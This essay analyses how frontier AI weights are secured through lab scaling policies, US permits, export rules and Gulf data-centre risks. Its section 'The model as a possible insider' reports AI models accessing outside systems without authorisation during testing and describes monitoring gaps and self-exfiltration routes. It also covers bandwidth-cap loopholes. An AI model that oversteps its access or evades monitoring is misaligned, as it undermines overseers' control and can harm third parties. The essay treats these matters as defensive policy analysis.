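The half of ASL-3 that covers misuse had a serious gap. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This didn't expose the weights, but it shows that a company can announce a protection and then fail to apply it everywhere for eleven months, which is a good reason for outside inspection.

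### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the latest version took effect on 8 July. It now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Model capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
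| Replacing scarce experts in developing new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automating or greatly speeding up the work of large research teams | Research into extreme security; central records of AI development, with AI searching them for threats | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive |

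SL4 therefore appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these alone because if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will determine how fast AI development moves.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it has to match them. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. It may also pause in other cases.

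It has also stopped listing the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, a developer should make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This lets a security team adapt as attacks change, but an engineer can't use it to work out how thick a wall should be or how many cables may leave a room.

GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow, but it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a good argument. On either view, the policy gives site planners no assurance that SL4 will be in place when a model requires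 it.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, a regular assessment that the new policy requires. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) praises how much the company disclosed. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, had not used its power to request an outside review. He expects the company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

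The rewrite also requires a public list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In May, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed a research project on extreme security from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. In October, it reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and explored which systems would take longest to adapt to isolated operation. The team mostly measured lost productivity and did not focus on comparable physical security. Anthropic now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

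In the same update, Anthropic added a goal for the physical security of data centres, with a deadline of July 2027, because it is building more of its own. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so it could cross its own threshold before its data centres meet the goal.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for hacking ability, which Anthropic's current policy lacks. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

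On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to expert assessments and to evaluations from "the past few days". The next day, the company announced a pause in internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Some of Astra's training and testing already met the requirements, but a "significant number" of workloads had to wait (eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*).

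A second cause was that other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both events as reasons the company temporarily slowed its work while it strengthened monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and containment. The company also made its test environments more isolated, according to Fortune (2026).

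OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. These dates don't show how long each Astra workload was paused. OpenAI also restricted who could use the model's strongest hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)), but such restrictions don't stop someone who has stolen the weights from using those abilities.

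The episode is good evidence that a capability trigger can stop valuable work within a day. It also shows that a trigger can come with little warning. The paused workloads had presumably run under weaker protection until then. Three weeks is long enough to change software, permissions and network settings, but not to shield a data hall or replace a generation of chips.

### The model as a possible insider

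Models from several developers reached outside systems without authorisation during testing or training in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three such cases involving Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Meta has reported similar behaviour (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

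In the Anthropic cases, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the incidents don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary work. But developers need to run such tests, often on their most capable models, and a site has to be safe while they do.

A threat baseline should include the model as a possible insider, as the SL5 draft does. Unlike an employee, a model can run as thousands of copies at once, at any hour, on machines it is supposed to be using. Staff vetting doesn't apply to it, and two-person approval helps only if the model can't use permissions people have already obtained.

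Limits on outbound bandwidth help less here than they do against theft. A model copying itself out has to move the whole file, but a command that attacks another company's computer can be very short. At 127 kilobits per second, a compressed two-terabyte model would take a year to leave, but a 1,000-byte command would take about 0.06 seconds. Test environments therefore need to be cut off from outside systems, except through connections that someone has approved for a particular test. At the design stage, that means separate hardware and cabling for dangerous tests, monitoring on machines that the model can't alter, and a way to cut the network by hand.

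The baseline also has to cover other companies' sites. Anthropic traced its three cases to a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment. It now requires organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use hardened sandboxes (sealed-off environments), according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

Monitoring is a weak point. Anthropic plans to watch for threats from both people and AI systems, but it acknowledged in its August report that some monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, as the security blog rud.is (2026) notes. Zvi writes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records.

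### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind also uses capability thresholds. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, and adds "tracked" capability levels in some areas alongside the existing critical ones. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies protections before a model reaches a critical level, which should give it more time than applying them at the threshold.

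Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomes the tracked levels and the stricter "Security Level 2+" standard. But it finds the governance section thin and says the framework still relies on Google DeepMind's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to set a written "security goal" that names the attackers their protections should stop. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The named attackers must include outsiders without state backing, insiders and any others the company expects. The code also treats models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage as an insider threat.

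Each company writes its own goal, so the code doesn't create a common baseline. It also lets companies add protections in stages as their models improve. But the goal has to reflect the capabilities a company expects its models to have, as well as their current ones. This could give the European Commission grounds to ask about a site that is still under construction. The Commission's powers to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and it sent developers requests for information that month. Such requests can reveal what a company is preparing for, but they don't give the Commission the power to block construction.

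### Warning time and building time

A late trigger works if

warning time ≥ time needed to add the protection

Anthropic's original policy tried to guarantee some warning by requiring a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, a measure of training that counts both computing power and better methods. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, the rate Anthropic uses as an example in its current policy. The buffer then lasts

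ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years, or about ten months

That is probably enough for SL3 controls, but not for a shielded hall or a new accelerator.

Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 because it didn't think anyone could yet measure such a buffer reliably. Measurement has since become harder. In February 2026, the company wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required more subjective judgements than it would like. By August, its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements between models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted as soon as they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, which brings the trigger forward by an unknown amount.

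Waiting to add shielding can still be cheaper than installing it at the start. Suppose that adding it later would stop a cluster of 100,000 accelerators for six months. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the lost computing time would be worth about $870 million. If there is a 30% chance that the site will need shielding, the expected loss is about $260 million, and the owner should be willing to spend up to that much on shielding at the start. If the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is about $17 million, and it may be better to leave space for shielding and install it only if a model requires it. Both expected losses leave out the cost of the later building work and the harm from a theft.

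The calculation also assumes that the owner would stop the cluster. OpenAI held back a training run for a few weeks, but no developer has yet faced a stop of six months or more for building work. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company could decide to continue without the protection if its rivals were doing the same.

Capability is therefore a reasonable trigger for protections that a company can add within months. Requirements for location, shielding, cabling and chips need a trigger that the company knows earlier, such as the planned size of the cluster. The company has to decide that size when it orders the power and the accelerators, long before it can test the model that will run on them.

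## Permission to build in the United States

A developer needs permission for much of what a large training cluster requires. Each application for land, power or a permit lets the reviewer ask how the site will protect its model weights, but in most cases no one is required to ask. The main exception is federal land, where the government can set terms as the landlord.

| Stage | Who decides | What they mainly examine | Could they examine the protection of weights? |
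|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The owner; on federal land, the Energy Department or the military | Rent, finances, fit with the site | Yes, through the lease |
| Foreign investment | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | Foreign owners, investors and tenants | Only in deals with a foreign party |
| Power connection | Utilities and state regulators | Capacity, reliability, cost to other customers | Not normally |
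| Environmental and local permits | Federal, state and local agencies | Air, water, wildlife, zoning, building codes | Not normally |
| Equipment | Federal departments, for some items | Foreign suppliers, exports of advanced chips | Only indirectly |
| Opening | Building inspectors; on federal land, also the landlord | Safety of the building, compliance with the lease | Only if the lease covers it |

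### The order that named model weights

On 14 January 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites where private companies could build frontier AI data centres. A data centre counted as "frontier" if it could produce a model roughly at the state of the art within a reasonable time, a test officials could apply to a building plan before any model existed.

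The order set security conditions at several stages:

- Applicants would submit a security plan, including rules on which people and materials could enter the site.
- The departments would consider the planned measures, and the applicant's ability to carry them out, when they chose the winners.
- Leases would require companies to follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards for all property at the site, "including AI model weights". The Commerce Department would identify the standards through NIST.
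- Companies would report their investors and limit the role of any that either department considered a security risk.
- The Defense Department would write rules, with penalties, to protect computing hardware on its sites, and the Energy Department would impose much the same rules on its own.

The departments could relax many of these conditions if they thought a condition did not serve national security or the public interest. The timetable was also too short for careful design work. Applicants would have had at most 30 days to respond to a solicitation, and the target for starting construction was 1 January 2026, about two weeks before the hardware rules were due. The order didn't specify what kind of attacker the sites should defend against, so the strength of the protection would have depended on the standards NIST found.

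### What survived the change of policy

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318 (Executive Office of the President, *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). The new order still offers federal land, but its main purpose is speed. It promises financial support for large projects and directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews. It has no equivalent of the earlier conditions on weights, lease standards or hardware.

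Its only security condition on land concerns military bases, which the Defense Department may lease "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping troops and their bases safe, so a base commander could satisfy the condition by checking that the tenant poses no danger to the base, without examining how the tenant protects its model weights.

After the revocation, departments could still set security terms in their own leases. In autumn 2025 the Energy Department invited proposals for data centres at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky (the law firm Perkins Coie lists the dates and offices). At Oak Ridge, at least, the department kept the idea of a security plan.

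### The security plan at Oak Ridge

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) requires every bidder for the Oak Ridge land to submit a plan for dealing with cyber, physical, supply-chain and other security risks. The clause doesn't mention model weights or specify which attackers the site must withstand. The department expects to refine the plan with the winning bidder, based on existing standards and the needs of the site. NIST had not yet published its draft on AI data centres when the department wrote the request.

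The security plan is one of 17 parts of the project plan, which is one of the two least important of five selection factors. The most important are the bidder's finances and what the government gets in return for the land. A weak security plan can still cause a bid to fail, because the department may reject a bidder if it finds a serious risk that nobody can sufficiently reduce. The department can also end a lease for the same reason, and it will review security throughout the lease.

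The clause sets no deadline for the final plan, so a developer could settle the cabling and walls before the department has finished asking questions. But the environmental rules give the department an opportunity to start its review earlier. The department must complete its environmental review before it signs a lease, or make the lease conditional on the result. Until then, the developer may prepare designs and permit applications but generally can't build. The department also has to approve the drawings for power, water and communications lines before it grants them a route across its land. Its staff could use those drawings to count the data connections leaving the site.

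### Federal land with public neighbours

Federal land is not necessarily secure. One of the two areas offered at Oak Ridge lies outside the national laboratory's fence, and a state highway runs through it. The other includes the footprint of a wartime uranium plant, now part of a national historical park. This area borders a museum and a visitor centre with a viewing platform over the footprint. The U.S. Department of Energy presumes that a new building there would have to convey the enormous scale of the old one to people on the platform. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the need for the building to attract little attention and keep eavesdroppers at a distance.

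The landlord also reserves the right to enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. A developer planning a weight enclave would have to agree in advance how inspectors and emergency crews can enter without being able to copy anything.

A nearby national laboratory brings expertise but may attract spies. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets could also find information close to nuclear weapons work. The government might mistake such a theft for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and respond more forcefully. CSIS thinks this prospect could deter some attackers, but it raises the danger of escalation.

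Problems with neighbours and visitors are easiest to avoid when choosing the land. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) recommend involving security staff before a company buys land or signs a lease, so that they can consider threats, present and future neighbours, the legal jurisdiction, and whether the site can meet physical security standards without expensive workarounds. The principles are voluntary and don't mention model weights, but a developer could follow this one at little cost. At Oak Ridge, bidders had to name their preferred land and submit a security plan in the same proposal, so security staff who joined after the award would have been too late to help choose the location.

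### The first awards

In July 2026 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a 1-gigawatt AI data centre. According to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, the lease still depends on permits, safety and security reviews, and other federal approvals, so officials still have a chance to review the design.

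At Paducah, the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a $100 billion campus on another former uranium site. The announced terms cover who pays, who supplies the power and when the campus should be ready, though accounts differ on whether that is 2031 or 2032. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data center and gas power complex* (2026) reports that Brookfield was still talking to companies that might use the space, so the department had chosen a developer before anyone had announced whose models would run there. The designers would have to guess how much protection a future tenant will need or leave room to add it.

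Brookfield expects to spend about 30% of the money on construction and power, and the remaining $70 billion on equipment such as servers and chips. That equipment will come from many suppliers, so a security review of the building alone would leave out most of the investment. The cleanup of the old plant is due to continue until 2065, so contractors will be working nearby for decades.

### Foreign investors and sensitive data

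Bidders at Oak Ridge must be American companies with majority domestic ownership and control. The department checks them for foreign influence and keeps monitoring them during the lease. But it allows foreign-led projects on some of its land. In Ohio, it has partnered with a group led by Japan's SoftBank to build gas power for a 10-gigawatt data centre, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*.

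CFIUS, a committee of federal agencies, can review foreign investment on private land as well. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, explains that CFIUS can review some foreign purchases and leases near military sites. It can also review foreign takeovers of American businesses, and some minority stakes in businesses with critical technology, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A board seat or access to unpublished technical information can be enough to let CFIUS review a small investment in one of those businesses.

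The review depends on whether the deal involves a foreign party, not on the value of the weights. A developer that sells a minority stake and a board seat to a foreign fund may have to explain its security arrangements to the committee. If the same developer raised all its money in the United States, it would normally avoid the review, although a foreign intelligence service could still bribe one of its technicians.

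The Justice Department's Data Security Program restricts business arrangements that could give certain countries, or people linked to them, access to bulk sensitive personal data or certain government-related data. WilmerHale advises developers to check suppliers, employees and investors against the program during planning. The program might apply to a training set of medical records, but its listed categories do not include model weights. It is less clear whether it would apply to a model that could reproduce those records.

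### Power, permits and equipment

The power connection often decides whether a site can open. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, calls limited power the biggest constraint on data centre construction and estimates that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. Developers have to request power early, so their requests would be a practical trigger for a security review. Grid regulators are poorly placed to carry out that review, because their job is to protect the grid and its customers. They do have a reason to care about hackers, though, because a hacker who controlled a site's workloads could suddenly raise or lower its demand by more than 100 megawatts.

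Environmental agencies examine harm to air, water and wildlife, and local authorities usually handle zoning and building codes. Oak Ridge's zoning rules don't apply to the land beside the laboratory because it is federal property, though developers are expected to coordinate with the city. If agencies shorten their environmental reviews, as the 2025 order intends, any security review run alongside them will also have less time.

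Equipment rules cover only some of the parts that could carry a backdoor. A federal order on the bulk-power system can restrict certain high-voltage equipment with foreign ties, but it excludes local distribution. American Security Project says American companies regularly buy circuit boards, cooling technology and optical transceivers from China. Transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, can carry much of a cluster's traffic. Export controls are meant to keep advanced chips from restricted users and give developers a reason to check their tenants, but they don't require a secure building.

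WilmerHale advises developers to find out where equipment and its software come from, and who will update and service it, before they buy. It also recommends purchase contracts that give them the right to test and replace the equipment. This advice is useful at any security level, but a developer can open a site without following it. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. Once the building passes its ordinary inspections, a company on private land can normally load the weights without further permission.

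### The British approach

The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gives operators more support from the security agencies. Its AI Growth Zones, announced in January 2025, offer selected sites help with planning and power. Neither policy appears to require an official to approve the protection of model weights before construction begins.

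### Whether permits should depend on security

A security condition would force developers to decide on walls, exits and suppliers while changing them still costs little. Any delay would depend largely on when the review starts. The Energy Department expects six to 18 months of preparation before construction. A four-month review that starts on the first day would finish before construction even if preparation took only six months. If the review started five months into that six-month period, it would delay construction by three months.

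With a three-month delay, the owner loses half as much computing time as with a six-month shutdown to refit the same cluster. An owner should therefore accept the delay only if the review lowers the chance of such a refit by at least 50 percentage points. An early review that causes no delay is worthwhile for a much smaller reduction. A government could reasonably accept more delay than the owner, because it must also consider the harm a theft would do to others.

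Opponents of new conditions have a good case where reviewers lack staff or clear standards, since an open-ended review could delay a site for months without improving it. Faster permits and better security are still compatible. The American Security Project asks for both, partly because spare data centres elsewhere would help the country cope with an attack on one.

Keeping the design secret is harder. Local planning files are often public, and a detailed floor plan could show a spy which room holds the encryption keys. Even the federal process involves outsiders. At the historic part of Oak Ridge, the parties to a preservation agreement would have to accept the building's design. All proposals to the U.S. Department of Energy also fall under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts some confidential material. The department tells bidders to mark such material and submit a second copy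 without it, but the department makes the final decision on what to release. It also advises bidders to leave out critically sensitive details, but a reviewer would need some of those details to judge the security plan.

One solution would be to separate the two reviews. Federal specialists could examine the protected drawings, much as nuclear regulators do, and give the local authority only a certificate that the design had passed. The public would then have to trust the specialists, and a federal agency would have to employ them, but none currently has overall responsibility for the security of data centres.

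The Energy Department could begin with its own leases by specifying the class of attacker a site must withstand and requiring a final security plan before construction. If the terms were too demanding, developers could move to private land. To prevent that, Congress would have to apply a similar condition there, perhaps to any site whose developer requests enough power to train a frontier model.

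## Data centres in the Gulf: export approval and drone strikes

Exporting advanced American AI chips to many countries requires a licence, so US officials can ask about an overseas site's security before the chips arrive. Most permits for domestic sites give officials no such opportunity. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, wrote two sets of security conditions for overseas data centres in 2024 and 2025 and has since abolished both.

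### Approval before the chips arrive

In October 2024, BIS invited data centres to apply for the status of validated end user (VEU), which let an approved site receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The programme covered countries where the chips needed a licence, except those under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, required applicants to submit:

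- a description of physical and digital security at every location that would hold the chips
- the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in, and a plan for staff security
- an explanation of the network's layout and the companies providing its services
- plans for cybersecurity, monitoring and responding to incidents
- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this, and the computing power each type of use required
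- any links with governments, armed forces or blacklisted organisations
- a plan to keep Chinese equipment and suppliers out of the data centre

The last item went further than anything a purely domestic site faces, since American data centres regularly buy Chinese parts.

Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed the applications. They could require a site visit before approval. The applicant's government also had to give assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely.

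An approval letter could set conditions specific to a site. The owner had to accept visits by American officials, report important changes promptly, and report twice a year on its chips, its customers and how they used the computing power. BIS could suspend or revoke the approval at any time.

An applicant therefore had to explain its network and physical security before it could use the programme to get chips. But developers did not have to apply before construction, so they could present officials with a finished building. The rule also specified no minimum standard or class of attacker. It was meant mainly to keep chips and computing power from reaching the wrong users, and its list of questions did not mention model weights. BIS expected about ten applications. It is unclear whether BIS approved any data centre before the programme ended.

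### Security terms for model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) added an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS argued that such models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber attacks or run mass surveillance.

The rule sorted countries into three groups: close partners, countries under arms embargoes, and a middle group of all other countries. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was in the middle group, along with India, Israel and Poland, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

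BIS wanted companies with VEU status to meet fixed security requirements. Their data centres would have had to follow the controls for FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal cloud scheme, plus nine more from the NIST catalogue. An accredited outside assessor would have certified compliance every year. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock patrols or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response. The requirements included three paragraphs from the Defense Department's design criteria for secure government rooms.

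Weights had to be kept on devices that no other organisation used. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country could not have unescorted access to the data centre. The company also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing its chips.

The rule came close to the bandwidth cap in the SL5 draft. A company had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, work out how much data it needed to send for its legitimate purpose, and block anything faster. If the permitted rate would let a thief extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions. For a two-terabyte model, the dividing line is

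16 trillion bits ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 1 megabit per second

The wording left two gaps. It did not mention compression, and a thief who shrank the file to a quarter of its size could take it through a 1-megabit connection in about a month and a half. It also applied the six-month test to each interface separately, so ten interfaces just below the limit could together release the whole file in about 18 days. A reviewer would have needed to add up the interfaces' rates, as with several weight enclaves.

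BIS also asked each company to analyse its adversaries' capabilities, intentions and opportunities. It did not say who those adversaries were, so two companies could have met the same list of controls while preparing for very different attackers.

### Where the weights could go

The diffusion rule let a VEU store a frontier model's controlled weights in a middle-group country such as the UAE if the facility met the main security requirements and its owner or operator was based, or had its ultimate parent, in a close partner country. Training such a model there, even in part, needed separate authorisation. Fine-tuning was allowed if it used no more than 25% of the computing used for the original training, and the rule did not restrict using a finished model to answer questions.

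These terms kept the largest training runs in the United States and its close partners, but they did less to prevent theft of model weights, because a site used only to run trained models still holds a complete copy of them.

A company with the broadest VEU status, based in a partner country, could also put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any single country outside the partner group. BIS wrote this limit to control the spread of chips, but the limit would also have capped the share of computing power a company could lose to a war in any one of those countries.

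None of the security terms took effect in practice. Companies had until January 2026 to meet the most important ones, but in May 2025 BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and announced that it would withdraw it (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). BIS formally withdrew the rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the withdrawal removed the export category for model weights and the whole data centre VEU programme.

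### The rules now in force

The November rule is mainly about who rents the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, a tiny part of a frontier cluster. The rule sets this threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

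An owner can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked sites. The rule also covers indirect customers, such as a company that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese firm. If a data centre refuses to say how it checks its customers, the supplier has to assume the worst (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

A data centre that starts renting too much computing power to a restricted company after it opens needs authorisation even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sites that already provided such access when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the details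 may still change.

Customer checks don't protect weights from a spy, who has no reason to become a customer.

The UAE has its own arrangement. BIS moved it into a more favoured group of countries in July 2026 but still requires licences for advanced chips, with exceptions for approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists them:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
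- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42, an Emirati AI company, and the related company Core42, for 270 days

The final recipient and every end user must be approved. G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on the list. The November rule kept the exception for approved recipients.

Other companies can apply too. BIS considers each case on national security and foreign policy grounds, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record, and consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. It aims to decide within 30 days. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined". The three approaches differ most in what they ask about security:

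| | VEU programme, 2024 | Diffusion rule, 2025 | UAE approvals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site security | Applicant describes its plans | Fixed minimum requirements | No published minimum apparent |
| Model weights | Not mentioned | Limits on storage, training and output rates | No specific terms apparent |
| Checks | Visits by American officials and half-yearly reports | Annual outside certification and BIS audits | Case-by-case review of applicants |
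| Status | Abolished | Never enforced, then abolished | In force |

BIS may still ask detailed security questions in private. It also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to stop chips from being diverted. But architects have less information in late 2026 than in January 2025 about what kind of wall or network would satisfy the agency.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

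The most prominent site these rules apply to is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre planned as part of a larger campus in Abu Dhabi. The partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. All three are now on the approved list, so the project can receive chips without individual licences as long as every end user is also approved.

An American operator helps because it can control accounts, encryption keys and the software that handles the weights. But whoever builds the site chooses the contractors who pour the floors and lay the cables, and the UAE controls the land, police, work permits and power supply. If the UAE ordered the operator to open a door, the operator could protest but probably couldn't keep the police out.

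RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to steal weights secretly. A host state could instead demand access openly, or send an inspector with a legitimate reason to enter the data centre. Even a state friendly to the United States could pose this risk. The UAE is a close military partner and, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a major investor in American AI, but it could still want a copy of a model that no Emirati company can build.

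Export rules no longer have a category for frontier weights, so they don't specifically prevent an approved company from holding them in Abu Dhabi. A licence condition, a contract or the agreement between the two governments might. The governments and companies do not appear to have published terms that would settle these questions:

- which models OpenAI may store at the site, and whether it may train frontier models there
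- who employs the guards and the technicians who replace broken hardware
- who holds the encryption keys, and in which country
- when Emirati officials may enter the server halls
- which class of attacker the site must withstand
- who inspects the site, and whether inspectors saw the design before construction

Details such as guard rotas and network diagrams should stay secret because they would help a spy. But American officials could publish the class of attacker the site is meant to withstand and the types of model allowed there without making a break-in easier. Outsiders could then judge whether the protection suits what the site holds.

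### The strikes of March 2026

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). In March, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a site in Bahrain was also damaged. The attacks caused outages. Iran later threatened the Stargate campus.

Counts of the affected sites can differ because a building can suffer damage without taking a direct hit. The distinction matters less to an owner than it seems, because a blast that cuts the power or starts a fire next door can stop the computers as effectively as a direct hit.

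Cloud companies usually spread a region's services over several data centres some distance apart, so that a fire or power failure at one leaves the others running. This works when failures are independent, but one military campaign can reach every site in a country or in neighbouring countries. The Gulf attacks affected sites in two countries.

Four months later, Washington made it easier to send chips to the UAE and cited the country's help during the war as one reason. The UAE's alliance with the United States improves its access to American technology but also gives Iran more reason to attack data centres there.

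### One copy or several

An owner who fears theft wants the weights in as few places as possible, but an owner who fears bombing wants a copy somewhere else. Suppose that each site has a 5% chance of losing its copy to an attack in a given year and a separate 5% chance of having it stolen. If the sites are independent, the risks are:

| Sites with a copy | Chance that every copy is destroyed | Chance that someone steals at least one |
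|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

A second copy of the model nearly eliminates the risk of losing it but almost doubles the risk of theft. A third adds very little protection against loss and still raises the risk of theft by more than four percentage points.

The benefit of a second copy depends on where it is kept. If four of the five percentage points come from a war that would destroy both sites, a second copy in the same country leaves about a 4% chance of losing both. The owner then takes on nearly all the extra risk of theft for very little protection against loss. A backup should therefore be outside the range of the same attacker, preferably in another region.

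The owner can also keep the copy as an encrypted file instead of a working copy, on a drive that is not connected to any network, and store the key elsewhere. A thief would then need to steal both. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting each, independently, the chance of getting both is 0.25%. But the owner has to protect the key from destruction as carefully as the file.

The conflict mostly disappears at a site that only runs a trained model to answer users' questions. The developer already has the original weights at home, so an attack on a Gulf site would destroy chips and interrupt service, but the developer would not lose the model. The site therefore needs no local backup. The operator could even delete the site's copy of the weights when an attack seems likely, provided it can tolerate an outage after a false alarm.

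Training is harder, because the newest weights may exist only where the training takes place. If a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $2 per accelerator-hour, sending a checkpoint abroad once a week still leaves up to $34 million of computing at risk. Daily copies would reduce this to $4.8 million but would require protecting seven times as many transfers. Under a tight bandwidth cap, couriers would have to carry the copies on encrypted drives, and flights may stop in wartime, when the owner most needs copies abroad.

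Backups of the weights don't replace the computing power lost when a site is destroyed, and rebuilding a gigawatt site would take years. Spreading the computing power over several sites protects it better, but each site that runs the model then needs a copy of it.

### What a private operator can withstand

A company can build data halls far enough apart that one blast doesn't stop them all. It can also separate the power feeds, keep spare transformers, divide the building to contain fires, and protect cooling equipment from debris. These are mostly layout decisions, so they belong in the design. These measures will help with a small drone or a near miss, but no reasonable building code would make a data centre survive repeated attacks by a state.

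Air defence is a job for governments. American nuclear rules likewise excuse plant owners from defending against enemy states, but the American military protects those plants. A data centre in the Gulf would depend mostly on the host country's forces, perhaps with American help. Its operator can't command either country's forces or know which targets they would protect first.

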